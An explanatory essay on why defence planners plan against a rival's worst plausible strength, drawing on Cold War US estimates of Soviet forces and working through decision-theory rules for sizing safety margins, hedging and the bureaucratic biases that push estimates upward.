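# The unequal costs of underestimating and overestimating a rival's military strength

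## The two errors and the case for planning against the worst

Armed forces take years to build, and a new missile or class of submarines stays in service for decades, so governments deciding how much to buy have to guess how strong a rival will become. If they guess too low, the country may be outmatched in a crisis. If they guess too high, it will own more weapons than it needed. Many defence planners have concluded that the first mistake is far worse, and so favour worst-case planning, which means sizing forces against the strongest force the rival could plausibly have rather than the one it is most likely to have. Most of the evidence on how this works comes from the Cold War, when the United States spent four decades estimating Soviet forces that it could see only in part. Governments now face a similar choice over advanced artificial intelligence.

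### What planners have to estimate

A rival's capability is what its forces could do, now or after a further buildup, and its intention is what its leaders mean to do with them. An intelligence service can count signs of capability, such as airfields, factories and missile tests, but intentions exist in a few people's heads and can change quickly. This makes it appealing to judge a threat by capability alone, an approach called capability-based assessment.

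Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter in the CIA's published history of its Soviet analysis, reports that the American agencies spent virtually all of their effort on capabilities, while judgements about intentions more often went in as assumptions. Between 1946 and 1952 the agencies wrote one series of estimates on whether Moscow meant to start a war and another on what Soviet forces could do in an attack. The second series assumed the worst case, usually eighteen months to two years ahead, and did not address how likely war was. The agencies moved the date of danger later as the years passed.

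The most authoritative product of this work was the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of the United States intelligence agencies on a question. NIEs on Soviet forces usually looked about five years ahead. For longer plans, the agencies added more detailed ten-year projections, which gave a range of uncertainty for each figure, as Defense Secretary Clark Clifford explained in the 1968 *Letter From Secretary of Defense Clifford*. The most likely estimate falls within such a range and is the analyst's best judgement of the rival's actual strength, with no safety margin added. The safety margin is the amount by which a plan exceeds what the most likely estimate calls for.

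### The asymmetry argument

In the simplest case, the rival turns out to be either strong or weak, and the planner can buy either a large force or a small one.

| | Rival turns out strong | Rival turns out weak |
|---|---|---|
| Large force | The force meets the threat | The force is bigger than it needed to be |
| Small force | The force falls short, with a risk of defeat or of having to give way | The force is enough, at the lowest cost |

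The argument for a large force compares the harm of having too little against a strong rival with the harm of having too much against a weak one. Garthoff gives the classic statement of this argument in explaining why American estimators leaned toward the most threatening plausible case. They reasoned that guessing too low might end in disaster and defeat, while guessing too high would at worst lead to "over insurance". Garthoff qualifies the second judgement with the words "it was believed", which signal his doubt.

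Planning against the worst resembles buying insurance. A householder pays a premium every year against a fire that will probably never happen, and does not feel cheated when none occurs. Likewise, a planner can justify buying the large force without thinking the rival is probably strong, as long as the chance is real and the loss would be enormous compared with the price of the extra weapons. Decision theory makes this reasoning exact. A loss function assigns a penalty to each error according to its size and direction. This determines the critical percentile, the point in the range of possible rival strengths that a plan should meet. The worse it is to underestimate the rival than to overestimate it, the higher that point lies.

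But the shortfall in the table creates only a risk of disaster. The rival must also be stronger than expected, and its leaders must realise this and choose to act on it. Garthoff lists several American underestimates from the 1950s, including a substantial underestimate of Soviet military manpower, and finds that none had an important influence on national policy. These errors concerned parts of the Soviet forces at a time when the United States held a large lead in long-range nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of how much a shortfall would harm a country without such a lead.

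Garthoff argues that it was up to policymakers to decide whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, but nobody ever asked them directly. Intelligence officers sometimes made the choice themselves by raising their estimates to be safe. If a planner then adds his own safety margin, the figure contains two margins, and no one has decided on the total.

### The worst plausible case in practice

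Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, made the case for planning against the worst in a public speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making sure the attacker would suffer unacceptably for it. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, held that this required the ability to destroy the aggressor's society even after absorbing a surprise attack. The danger was a Soviet first-strike capability, meaning the ability to attack first and eliminate the other country's retaliatory forces. He said that planners calculating the force required must be "conservative in all our estimates" of a potential aggressor's capabilities and intentions, and that security depended on assuming a "worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it.

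McNamara did not believe the worst case was the actual one. He told the same audience that the Soviet Union had no first-strike capability, could not acquire one in the foreseeable future and was probably not trying to. He then said Soviet intentions were in a sense irrelevant, because the United States would keep its ability to retaliate regardless.

The case for worst-case planning is strongest for nuclear deterrence, because a failure would be close to total and nobody could repair it afterwards. Such planning produced very large American forces. According to McNamara, the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert, and 400 delivered on the Soviet Union would be enough to destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. The ratio of more than five to one gives a rough sense of the American margin, but overstates it, because the 400 would have to survive a surprise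 attack and get past Soviet defences.

Clifford's letter shows the routine behind such figures. Each year the Secretary of Defense sent the President a memorandum on strategic forces, and the analysis in it went through several stages:

1. Analysts tested the planned American forces against the upper end of the projected range for every element of the Soviet strategic forces at once.
2. They repeated the test on the supposition that the United States had lost a major component of its own forces to some unforeseen technological breakthrough.
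3. They invented a "greater-than-expected threat", designed specifically to take away the American ability to retaliate, and looked for forces that would restore it.

Combining the upper ends of the ranges produces a case less likely than any single upper figure suggests. If five elements each had a one-in-ten chance of reaching the top of its range, and they moved independently, the chance of all five doing so would be one in 100,000. In reality they would not be independent. A general Soviet build-up would raise them together, while a fixed Soviet budget would mean that more of one left less for another. The combined case is less likely either way, and it was only the starting point for the harsher tests.

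The asymmetry argument also has no natural stopping point, because a stronger rival is always conceivable and the same reasoning recommends preparing for that one too. Planners therefore have to limit themselves to plausible threats. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on forces for the fiscal years 1968 to 1972 shows how McNamara drew this limit. He expected the Soviet Union to have 660 to 1,000 intercontinental missiles in 1971, against 1,045 American ones. He also described a worst case, "unlikely, but possible", in which the Soviets built an extensive missile defence and fitted their heavy SS-9 missiles with several accurate, separately targeted warheads. He estimated that this would cost the Soviet Union about $30 billion over five years, raising its spending on strategic forces by roughly 40 per cent, and he recommended new submarine missiles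 and decoys to overcome the defences.

He stopped there, writing that more extreme threats were possible but so unlikely, given Soviet technology and the expense, that they called for no further action for the moment. He priced additional hedges, including ten new missile submarines at $2.4 billion over the five years, but declined to commit to any of them. Worst-case planning can produce a finite budget only if it takes probability and cost into account at some point, as he did here.

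The Pentagon did not apply the rule of planning for the worst to every mission. McNamara distinguished the forces needed for retaliation from those meant to limit damage to the United States if war broke out anyway. Damage-limiting forces, he wrote, "cannot and need not work with near perfection under all conditions" and should insure against the most probable risks. Clifford confirms that the analysts used likely scenarios for this purpose instead of worst-case ones. The same officials planned for either the worst or the probable against the same rival, depending on how serious a shortfall would be.

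The margin proved useful at least once. The 1965 NIE projected that the Soviets would have between 514 and 582 operational intercontinental missile launchers by fiscal 1968, and McNamara had to raise the figure to between 600 and 700 when they sped up construction. In another draft memorandum to Johnson, on whether to deploy the Nike-X missile defence, he noted that the Soviet build-up had exceeded the previous year's NIE but had stayed within the "higher than expected" case used to plan the American programme. A programme based only on the most likely estimate would have needed to be revised quickly.

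### What the argument takes for granted

Buying fire insurance costs a householder only money and does not make a fire more likely. Planners who describe surplus weapons as insurance assume the same is true of weapons, even though a rival government is watching what they buy and may respond.

The table above assumes that the planner's choice of force does not affect the rival's strength. Garthoff finds that American estimators treated Soviet intentions and capabilities as "given" and, with rare exceptions, did not consider that American policy, including the response to the perceived threat, might shape the threat itself. McNamara did consider it, in the same speech that recommended assuming the worst. According to the archive summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he warned that a heavy American missile defence would strongly motivate the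 Soviets to enlarge their offensive forces until they had cancelled it out. If a rival responds like that, buying the large force makes the strong rival more likely, and the extra spending may bring no extra safety.

This difficulty is known as the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. McNamara gave an example in his memorandum on the 1968–72 forces, observing that the Soviets seemed to regard American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans regarded Soviet forces.

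How much such reactions matter is in dispute. Albert Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, rejected the prevailing doctrine that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet programmes, compounded the error with worst-case analysis and so drove the arms spiral, in which each side's reaction prompts another from its rival. He tested the claim of invariable overestimation against 51 newly declassified American predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers. A planner can therefore accept that reactions are possible and still deny that they were strong enough to undermine the case for a margin.

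The assumption that an overestimate costs only money is easier to doubt, because a government that believes its rival is stronger than it really is may also give way in a dispute it could have won. In December 1960 Air Force Intelligence, dissenting from an NIE, warned that within two years the Soviets might feel strong enough to offer the United States "the choice of war or of backing down". The Cuban missile crisis came at the end of that period, but as Garthoff points out, it stemmed from Soviet weakness, and the Soviet Union backed down.

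Even the extra spending can be hard to explain as insurance. In a passage of the 1967 speech that The New York Review of Books quoted in its 1968 review of McNamara's book *The Essence of Security*, he conceded that the American lead in warheads was "much more than we require". He said that in 1961 the Soviets had very few intercontinental missiles but could have built many, and the United States "had to insure" against that. The reviewer did not believe him. In the reviewer's account, the new administration knew that the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead, did not exist, and it built more missiles than it thought necessary in order to appease the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the aviation lobby after cancelling a bomber. The two accounts are partly about different things, since McNamara was talking about what the Soviets might build later and the missile gap concerned what they already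 had. But the dispute shows a weakness of the insurance argument, which can justify almost any surplus after the fact, including one that somebody wanted for other reasons.

The argument also depends on the assumption that a larger force never makes war more likely. McNamara's own list of ways a nuclear war might begin included a Soviet attack launched for fear of an American pre-emptive strike. An NIE of February 1960 judged that the Soviets thought it necessary to keep their missile build-up from provoking an American preventive attack, meaning one begun for fear that the rival will be stronger later. Garthoff adds that Soviet intelligence estimates, like American and NATO ones, always assumed that the other side would start the war, so each side was inclined to read the other's safety margin as preparation for an attack.

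How much reason extra military spending gives the rival to strike early depends largely on what the money buys. Additional submarines give it little reason if they can survive an attack and their missiles are too inaccurate to destroy the rival's missiles in their silos. Additional accurate missiles in fixed silos give it more reason, because they could disarm the rival if launched first but would be lost if the rival struck first.

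## How unequal costs should shift a plan

A planner who accepts that a shortfall is worse than a surplus still has to decide how large the safety margin should be. Calling a shortfall "far worse" does not help the planner choose between a margin of 10 per cent and one of 300 per cent. The right size depends on how much worse a shortfall is and how unsure the analysts are about the rival's strength, and a short formula combines the two.

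### The percentile rule

Suppose analysts can place the rival's future strength on a single scale. The planner measures his own force by the strongest rival it could cope with, so a plan of 120 copes with any rival up to 120. Each unit of shortfall against the rival's actual strength costs u, and each unit of excess costs v.

Now imagine the planner adding units one at a time. If the rival turns out to be stronger than the plan so far, the next unit saves u. Otherwise the next unit is surplus and costs v. Let p be the probability that the rival is no stronger than the current plan. On average the next unit saves u(1 − p) and costs vp, so it is worth buying while the saving is larger. The planner should stop where the two are equal:

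u(1 − p) = vp, which gives p = u/(u + v)

That value of p is the critical percentile. Calculus gives the same result, and *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (2020) uses that method. The average cost of a plan q is u times the average shortfall plus v times the average excess. Its derivative is vF(q) − u(1 − F(q)), where F(q) is the probability that the rival's strength is at most q, and the cost is lowest where the derivative is zero. Textbooks present this as the problem of a newsvendor who must order papers before knowing how many customers will come. Francis Edgeworth worked on a version of it in 1888 for banks deciding how much cash to hold.

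If a rival's strength follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, the most likely strength is 100, and there is about a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between 70 and 130. If a unit of shortfall costs nine times as much as a unit of excess, the critical percentile is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent. The 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the plan should assume a strength of about 138, a safety margin of about 38. If a shortfall costs only twice as much, the plan should assume about 113.

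| Cost of a unit short, against a unit of excess | Critical percentile | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50th | 100 |
| 2 to 1 | 67th | 113 |
| 9 to 1 | 90th | 138 |
| 99 to 1 | 99th | 170 |
| 999 to 1 | 99.9th | 193 |

The plan rises slowly as the cost ratio grows, so a planner does not need to know the ratio exactly. A planner who assumes 9 to 1 when the true ratio is 20 to 1 has an average cost only about 9 per cent higher than under the best plan. Getting the ratio right matters much more when it is near or below one. The derivation also holds when u is smaller than v. If an excess cost twice as much as a shortfall, the plan should be about 87, below the most likely estimate.

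The margin also grows in proportion to the uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 15 instead of 30, the 9-to-1 margin would be 19. Planners who add a fixed percentage to every estimate therefore add too much when they know the rival well and too little when they do not.

Real losses may not rise in proportion to the shortfall, since a small shortfall might lose the whole war or make no difference. Whatever the loss function, the planner can still choose the plan with the lowest average loss. Suppose any shortfall brings a defeat that costs 1,000, and each unit of force costs 1. Buying more stops being worthwhile once an extra unit cuts the chance of defeat by less than one in 1,000, which happens at about 168 on the same curve. If defeat cost 10,000, the plan would be about 194. The best plan is finite even for a very large disaster, provided the chance of a very strong rival falls off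 quickly enough.

### Adding the margin only once

The cost ratio should enter this calculation only after the analysts have described what the rival might have, because several planners may use the same estimate for different purposes. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) makes the general point that each forecast user's best single figure is the percentile set by that user's own costs. If the Pentagon's cost ratios had been 9 to 1 for retaliatory forces and 2 to 1 for damage-limiting forces, the same distribution would have given a plan of 138 for retaliation and 113 for limiting damage. If the intelligence agencies had reported only 138, the planners of the damage-limiting forces could not have worked back to 113 without knowing that the figure included a margin and how large it was.

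A single-number forecast is ambiguous even when nobody means to mislead. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats choosing that number as a separate decision. The mean is best if penalties grow with the square of the error, the median if they grow in proportion to it, and a higher or lower percentile if they are heavier in one direction than the other. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, concluded that anyone who wants a useful single forecast must either tell the forecaster the loss function beforehand or specify the feature they want, such as the mean or a particular percentile.

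He illustrated what goes wrong otherwise with a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true mean each day. A "pessimist" always forecast 0.05 and an "optimist" always forecast 5. The pessimist had a lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist won by another common measure. A forecaster who knows nothing can therefore score well if the scoring favours his habitual answer. Similarly, an intelligence office that hears complaints only when it guesses too low can appear to do well by always guessing high.

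Safety margins also accumulate when offices don't disclose them. Suppose three offices each add a margin on the assumption that a shortfall is 9 times as bad as an excess. Intelligence officers estimate the rival's strength at 100 but report 138. A military staff takes 138 as the most likely figure and adds 38, and the budget office then does the same with the staff's figure, which brings the plan to about 215. On the original curve, the rival's strength exceeds 215 about once in 17,000 cases, so the plan would be right only if a shortfall were about 17,000 times as bad as an excess.

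If each unit of excess costs 1 and each unit of shortfall costs 9, a plan with no margin has an average cost of about 120. The correct plan of 138 lowers this to 53. The plan with three margins has an average cost of 115, almost all of it from excess, so the second and third margins cancel nearly all of the first one's benefit.

The figure of 17,000 depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare. An official defending the plan of 215 could reply that rivals surprise people more often than that, and nobody has enough data on past rivals to say how likely such extreme values are. But the plan is far too large for a cost ratio of 9 to 1 even on a curve with much heavier tails. On a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same 90th percentile, for instance, the rival exceeds 215 about once in 124 cases, so the plan suits a cost ratio of about 123 to 1.

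American estimates seldom gave planners the probabilities they needed. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, surveyed 379 declassified NIEs written between 1964 and 1994. Of these, 200 examined a single possibility without explaining any alternative, and only 16 expressed any probability numerically. Several NIEs on Soviet strategic forces set out "illustrative force models" without saying how likely each one was. A planner can easily pick the most alarming model from such a list, because nothing marks it as less likely than the rest. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this failing probability neglect, and they give the 2002 NIE on Iraqi weapons as a leading example. Its readers already knew what an Iraqi nuclear weapon would mean and needed to know how likely one was, but the estimate attached no likelihood to its judgement that Iraq had continued its weapons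 programmes.

### Deciding without probabilities

Some planners would answer that honest probabilities do not exist, because there was only one Soviet Union and so no way to count how often it would double its missile force. Defence analysts sometimes call this deep uncertainty. Davis (2012) reviews two decades of work on planning under uncertainty at RAND, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon. Decision theorists have proposed rules that need only a list of what might happen, without probabilities. Two of these rules are close to what military planners do in practice.

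Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. (When the outcomes are losses, writers often call it minimax.) Suppose the planner believes only that the rival's strength lies somewhere between 40 and 160. Each unit of force costs 1, and each unit short does damage of 10. This matches the earlier ratio, since a missing unit does 10 of damage but saves its price of 1. Whatever the planner buys within that range, the worst outcome is a rival with a strength of 160, and the total of spending and damage in that case is lowest if he buys 160. Maximin is therefore pure worst-case planning. In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), the security technologist Bruce Schneier objects that this way of thinking means imagining the worst outcome and then treating it as certain.

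Minimax regret is a less severe rule. Regret is the difference between what a choice turns out to cost and what the best choice would have cost if the planner had known the truth, and the rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With a plan of q, the regret is 9(160 − q) if the rival's strength turns out to be 160, and q − 40 if it turns out to be 40. The largest regret is smallest where these are equal, at q = 148. In general, the rule places the plan u/(u + v) of the way from the bottom of the range to the top. The percentile rule would give the same plan if every strength in the range were equally likely, so in this problem a planner who uses minimax regret is in effect assuming that distribution without discussing it.

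The maximin and regret plans both depend heavily on the top of the range. If someone argues that a strength of 220 is conceivable, the maximin plan rises from 160 to 220 and the regret plan from 148 to 202, whether the chance of 220 is one in ten or one in a million. Under the percentile rule, a one-in-a-million possibility would hardly move the plan.

A choice between fleets illustrates another, odder defect of minimax regret. Each cost in the table is the price of the fleet plus the damage from any shortfall, in billions of dollars.

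| | Bill if rival is strong | Bill if rival is weak | Largest regret, without the third option | Largest regret, with the third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fleet | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Small fleet | 11 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| No fleet | 18 | 0 | – | 12 |

If the only options are a large and a small fleet, the rule selects the large one. If having no fleet is added as an option, the rule selects the small one, even though having no fleet is the worst of the three by the same test. A staff officer could therefore steer the decision by adding an option that nobody wants. A planner who weights the costs by probability avoids this problem, because he prefers the large fleet to the small one whenever the chance of a strong rival is above four in nine, whatever the other options are.

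Deciding what counts as the worst case has proved hard in practice. Regulations that took effect in 1979 required American agencies to include a "worst case analysis" in an environmental impact statement whenever they lacked important information about a serious harm and could not obtain it. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that wrote the regulation, reviewed the results in the Federal Register (1985). Many commenters had pointed out that one can always make a worst case worse by adding another variable. Paul Slovic, a researcher on risk, told the Council it was not surprising that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". A court had ordered the Bureau of Land Management to analyse a case in which its herbicides caused cancer, although the bureau argued that no credible data supported this and that the analysis would be guesswork.

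The Council abolished the requirement the following year, explaining in the Federal Register (1986) that the method could breed "endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies still had to consider catastrophes of low probability, but only where credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. In 1983 the Council had suggested a minimum probability below which agencies need not consider a catastrophe, but it withdrew the idea after critics warned that it would weaken the analysis of rare and severe harms. Defence planners also have trouble setting a limit, but no courts or published comments expose the problem. After the Cold War, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives, a think tank critical of Pentagon planning, "uncertainty hawks" among the planners treated any danger that seemed remotely possible as worth attention.

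A worst-case rule can also hide improvements that do not affect the worst case. *Managing Risk in USAF Force Planning*, a 2009 RAND report for the US Air Force by Frank Camm and colleagues, proposes a scorecard in which each row is a possible future, such as a major insurgency or a nuclear threat by another state, and each column is a package of forces. Senior officers fill in the probability of each future under each package and the damage it would do, on a scale up to 20. In the published scorecard, which uses numbers invented for illustration, the worst entry for the current force is a nuclear crisis, at 20. A package that helps partner countries fight insurgents leaves that entry at 20, so a planner using maximin would see no gain. Yet the average damage, weighted by probability, falls from 5.1 with the current force to about 4.0 with the partner package, mostly because the package makes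 an insurgency both less likely and less harmful.

Camm and colleagues still relied partly on worst-case reasoning. To keep the list of futures short, they chose the scenario within each type of threat that would demand the greatest American effort, which raises the damage scores. A planner should therefore check whether the probability in each row of the scorecard refers to the whole type of threat or only to its most demanding scenario. Multiplying the likelihood of the whole type by the damage from its worst scenario overstates the danger.

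### Possibility against probability

Scholars of international politics disagree about which kind of reasoning governments use. Stephen Brooks's *Dueling Realisms* (1997) describes this disagreement within realism, the school of thought that sees world politics as competition between self-interested states with no authority above them. Neorealists, whose best-known theorist is Kenneth Waltz, hold that the mere possibility of conflict shapes what states do. Writers such as Robert Gilpin, whom Brooks labels postclassical realists, hold that states respond to the probability of conflict and will accept a small military risk for a large enough economic gain.

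The best argument from neorealists such as John Mearsheimer starts with the point that no state can be certain of another's intentions, and that a government with benign aims today may have hostile ones tomorrow. Losing a war can mean the end of the state, and a government that relaxes because a neighbour seems friendly may discover its mistake too late to rearm.

Much of this fits within the percentile rule. The enormous cost of defeat is a reason to use a large u, and uncertainty about intentions is a reason to draw a wide distribution, but neither is a reason to ignore probability altogether. To justify that, a neorealist must also claim that estimates of intentions are so unreliable that they carry no information. Brooks notes that the three reasons neorealists give (the cost of war, unknowable intentions and the lack of any protection except one's own defences) do not compel a rational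 state to plan for the worst. In his view, neorealists assume that it will, and most of what their theory explains depends on that assumption. He compares the assumption to the minimax rule, which also needs no probabilities.

The best argument against planning for the worst is that it is also risky. Military strength ultimately rests on a productive economy, so a state that always puts immediate readiness first may be weaker in twenty years. Postclassical realists add that the danger of war varies with things a government can observe, such as technology, geography and the economic returns from conquest. A state that prepares equally hard at all times wastes effort in safe periods.

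Brooks tested the two views on recent events. German defence spending had fallen every year since 1990, and the Japanese cabinet approved military cuts in 1995, although neorealists had predicted that both countries would build up their forces to balance American power. By June 1996 Ukraine had sent Russia the last of the 1,900 nuclear warheads it inherited from the Soviet Union, although Mearsheimer had predicted in 1993 that it would keep them, given its tense relations with Russia. In return it received a promise of more than $900 million in American aid, forgiveness of its energy debts to Russia and supplies of nuclear fuel. Brooks argued that the high economic cost of keeping the weapons had outweighed the security fears, which fits the postclassical view better.

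These cases are evidence of how governments behave, but they do not settle how governments ought to. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. It is unclear whether Ukraine could have afforded to keep a working nuclear force for two decades, or whether one would have prevented the war. The bad outcome does not prove that Ukraine was wrong to give up its nuclear weapons when it did. The case still supports the neorealists' warning that a neighbour's intentions can change within the lifetime of the weapons a state has given up. A planner using probabilities should therefore estimate the danger over the whole time it would take to rebuild the capability, not only over the next few years.

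### Paying to know more before committing

Better information reduces the cost of both shortfall and excess, while the choice of a percentile only divides the cost of uncertainty between them. At the best plan for a ratio of 9 to 1, the average cost of error is about 1.75 times the standard deviation, which gives the 53 in the earlier example. If new intelligence halves the standard deviation to 15, the average cost falls to about 26, and the average plan falls from 138 to about 119. The planner should be willing to pay up to the price of about 26 surplus units of force for that intelligence, and up to the price of about 53 for perfect knowledge.

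The intelligence is worth this much only if it arrives before the planner commits and could change what he buys. If waiting a year for it would leave the country exposed at an average cost of more than 26, the planner should decide now with the information he has.

Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest a way to tell whether waiting is worthwhile. Analysts should report how likely an outcome is and, separately, how confident they are in that estimate, based on how solid the evidence is. Two analysts may both put the chance of an event at 50 per cent, one from a great deal of conflicting evidence and the other from a few scraps. New reports will hardly change the first analyst's estimate but could change the second's a lot. Low confidence is therefore a reason to consider collecting more intelligence before acting, while high confidence in an even chance suggests that waiting longer will achieve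 little.

The most valuable reports are those that could change an estimate the most, and these are often surprising. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that standard practice works against such reports. Under the US Army's manual on human intelligence, collectors grade each report partly on whether it agrees with what they already know, which lowers the grade of a surprising one. In 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a warning that Japan planned to attack Hawaii. Navy intelligence traced it to the Peruvian ambassador's chef and discarded it. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that several weak reports of this kind would together have deserved attention, though not that the Navy should have acted on the chef's word. Analysts can't notice that there are several if they discard each one as it arrives, so the easiest useful step for a planner may be to keep such reports on file.

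American environmental rules eventually took a similar approach. When the Council on Environmental Quality dropped the worst-case requirement, it still required agencies to obtain any missing information essential to the choice, unless the overall cost was exorbitant. An agency had to try to reduce its uncertainty before evaluating what remained.

### Hedges that can grow or shrink

Planners can also limit the harm from both errors by hedging, which means making inexpensive commitments now that they can expand or reverse later. A hedge makes a larger force available if the rival turns out to be strong. Examples include researching a weapon that the country does not yet build and keeping a production line open with parts in stock.

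The running example shows what such a hedge could save. A finished unit still costs 1 and each unit short still does damage of 10. Suppose the planner can also pay 0.2 to keep the capacity to build a unit later, and then 1.3 to build it in a hurry if the rival proves strong. For any given unit, the best choice depends on the chance that he will need it. Buying it now costs 1 for certain. Keeping the capacity costs 0.2 plus 1.3 times the chance of needing it. Doing nothing costs 10 times that chance. Comparing the three gives a simple policy:

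1. Buy the unit now if the chance of needing it is above about 62 per cent.
2. Keep the capacity to build it if the chance is between about 2 and 62 per cent.
3. Do nothing if the chance is below about 2 per cent.

On the curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, this means about 91 finished units and the capacity to build another 69. The plan now covers a rival of up to 160, compared with 138 under the best plan without hedges, and uses 47 fewer finished units. The average cost of error falls from 53 to about 29. The planner wastes much less if the rival turns out to be weak and is better protected if it turns out to be strong.

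Being able to reverse a purchase helps in a similar way. Some equipment, such as transport aircraft, may find civilian buyers if the threat fades. If the planner could recover half the price of any surplus unit, each one would cost only 0.5. The critical percentile would rise to about 95 and the plan to about 149, and the average cost of error would fall to about 31. Cheaper surplus therefore justifies a larger margin, while a planner who buys specialised weapons that nobody else wants should keep the margin smaller.

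The value of a hedge depends on whether the extra units can be ready in time. In the example above, the planner always learns the rival's strength early enough to build them. If there were only a 50 percent chance of delivering them in time, the best plan would change to about 132 finished units, with capacity for only about 18 more. So a hedge is worth most against build-ups that are slow and easy to observe. It is worth little against a rival that could acquire a decisive capability within months, or whose progress the intelligence agencies would notice only after the fact.

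## Why agencies and armed services lean toward high estimates

The percentile rule depends on analysts' description of what the rival might have, and an error has different consequences for those analysts than for the country. A planner who receives a figure of 138 cannot tell from the number alone whether the office that produced it was being careful, protecting itself or arguing for a larger budget.

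### Blame for the missed threat

An unpredicted attack is obvious the day it happens, and investigators soon ask who had the evidence. An overestimate is harder to notice. If the rival never attacks, the government can conclude that its preparations worked, and years may pass before anyone learns how small the rival's forces were. In *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012), for example, Herbert Lin quotes President Lyndon Johnson saying in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown American guesses about enemy missiles to be "way off", and that the country had been building things it did not need.

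An analyst who guesses high therefore avoids criticism, while taxpayers pay for the extra weapons. Suppose each unit of shortfall costs the country 9 times as much as a unit of excess, but the analyst expects 99 times as much trouble for each unit he guesses low as for each unit he guesses high. On the earlier curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, he would report 170 instead of 138. A planner who bought enough weapons to match an estimate of 170 would raise the average cost of error from 53 to about 71.

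Offices feel this pressure as well as individuals. An agency that issues a reassuring estimate over the objections of others will bear the blame alone if it proves wrong. In April 1950 the CIA judged that Soviet leaders would not necessarily attack even once they had 200 atomic bombs. The State Department's intelligence bureau and all the military intelligence offices dissented. Garthoff, who thinks the CIA's judgement was sensible, writes that the agency abandoned it under pressure two months later.

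Agencies are sometimes blamed for exaggeration. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraqi weapons, written a year after the agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, became one of the most criticised American estimates ever. Lin cites the political scientist Robert Mandel, who found worst-case planning especially evident in the American government after those attacks, because officials believed the agencies had underestimated al-Qaeda. Whether agencies face pressure to estimate high or low may therefore depend partly on which error they made last.

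### Services that report on their own rivals

In the CIA's early years, its directors left each armed service mainly responsible for intelligence in its own field. The Air Force therefore took the lead in estimating Soviet bombers while also asking Congress for money to build American ones. A high estimate strengthened its case, at the expense of taxpayers and the other services, which were competing for the same funds.

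The Cold War missile forecasts fit this explanation, since the Air Force's were the highest and the Army's and Navy's the lowest. But Garthoff does not attribute the difference to budgets, and the services also disagreed about Soviet aims. For three decades Air Force intelligence dissented from most NIEs on Soviet strategic forces, arguing that Moscow wanted decisive superiority. An officer who believed that would expect more missiles regardless of his service's budget. Interest and belief are hard to separate, because people who spend their careers in bombers tend to become convinced that bombers are important.

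A desire for money also doesn't explain the low estimates. Through the mid-1950s the National Intelligence Estimates, which relied on the services for most of their military figures, expected the Soviet medium bomber force to level off at about 700 aircraft. By 1960 it had more than twice that many. Medium bombers threatened Europe more than the United States, so they may have been less useful in budget arguments, but a service trying to raise alarm would probably have given a higher estimate.

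Outsiders should be cautious about accusing an agency of bending its analysis. Reviewing a book by the political scientist Richard Betts in The American Interest (2007), one writer noted that an aggrieved analyst can easily mistake criticism for political pressure. Betts quotes the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal as saying that those who complain of such pressure are sometimes just "losers in bureaucratic battles". Betts had also been sceptical of these complaints, but the 2002 estimate on Iraq made him reconsider.

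### Gaps filled with assumptions

When the evidence runs out, estimators often ask what forces the rival needs. Cold War estimators called the answer a "requirement" and tended to work it out by mirror-imaging, which means assuming that the rival wants and builds what one's own side would in its place.

In 1954 American estimators expected the Soviet Union to have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, although the Soviet Air Force had no experience of refuelling in flight. It eventually acquired about 70. American planners cared most about intercontinental attack and assumed that Soviet planners did too.

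Mirror-imaging also produced estimates that were far too low. In 1960 the NIEs put the Soviet "requirement" for medium- and intermediate-range missiles at 250 launchers, but the force reached 709. These missiles could hit Europe but not the United States. American estimators thought of Europe as a "peripheral" theatre, but Soviet leaders, with NATO's nuclear forces close to their borders, did not. Mirror-imaging therefore leads estimators to overestimate the weapons their own side values and underestimate the others. This suits a service whose priorities it seems to confirm, but it harms the country, which prepares for tankers that do not exist and overlooks missiles aimed at its allies.

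### Counting weapons without counting skill

Analysts who judge a rival only by its capabilities leave out how well its people would use them, so, as Lin points out, they must assume an enemy who makes no mistakes. They know their own country's defences well and tend to assume that these will perform at an average level. Suppose two evenly matched sides each perform between 60 and 100, with an average of 80. The analysts compare the rival attacker's 100 with their own side's 80 and conclude that the attacker will win. Analysts on the other side could use the same method to conclude that the defender will win.

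Lin argues that this problem is worse in cyberspace, where hard information is so scarce. An analyst who has never seen a rival's new tank can still be sure that it will not cross rough ground at 100 miles an hour. Software has no such limits, and an analyst has to inspect the code to know what it can do. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It would have spread even further without an error in the part that chose its targets, and researchers learned of the error only by reading the code.

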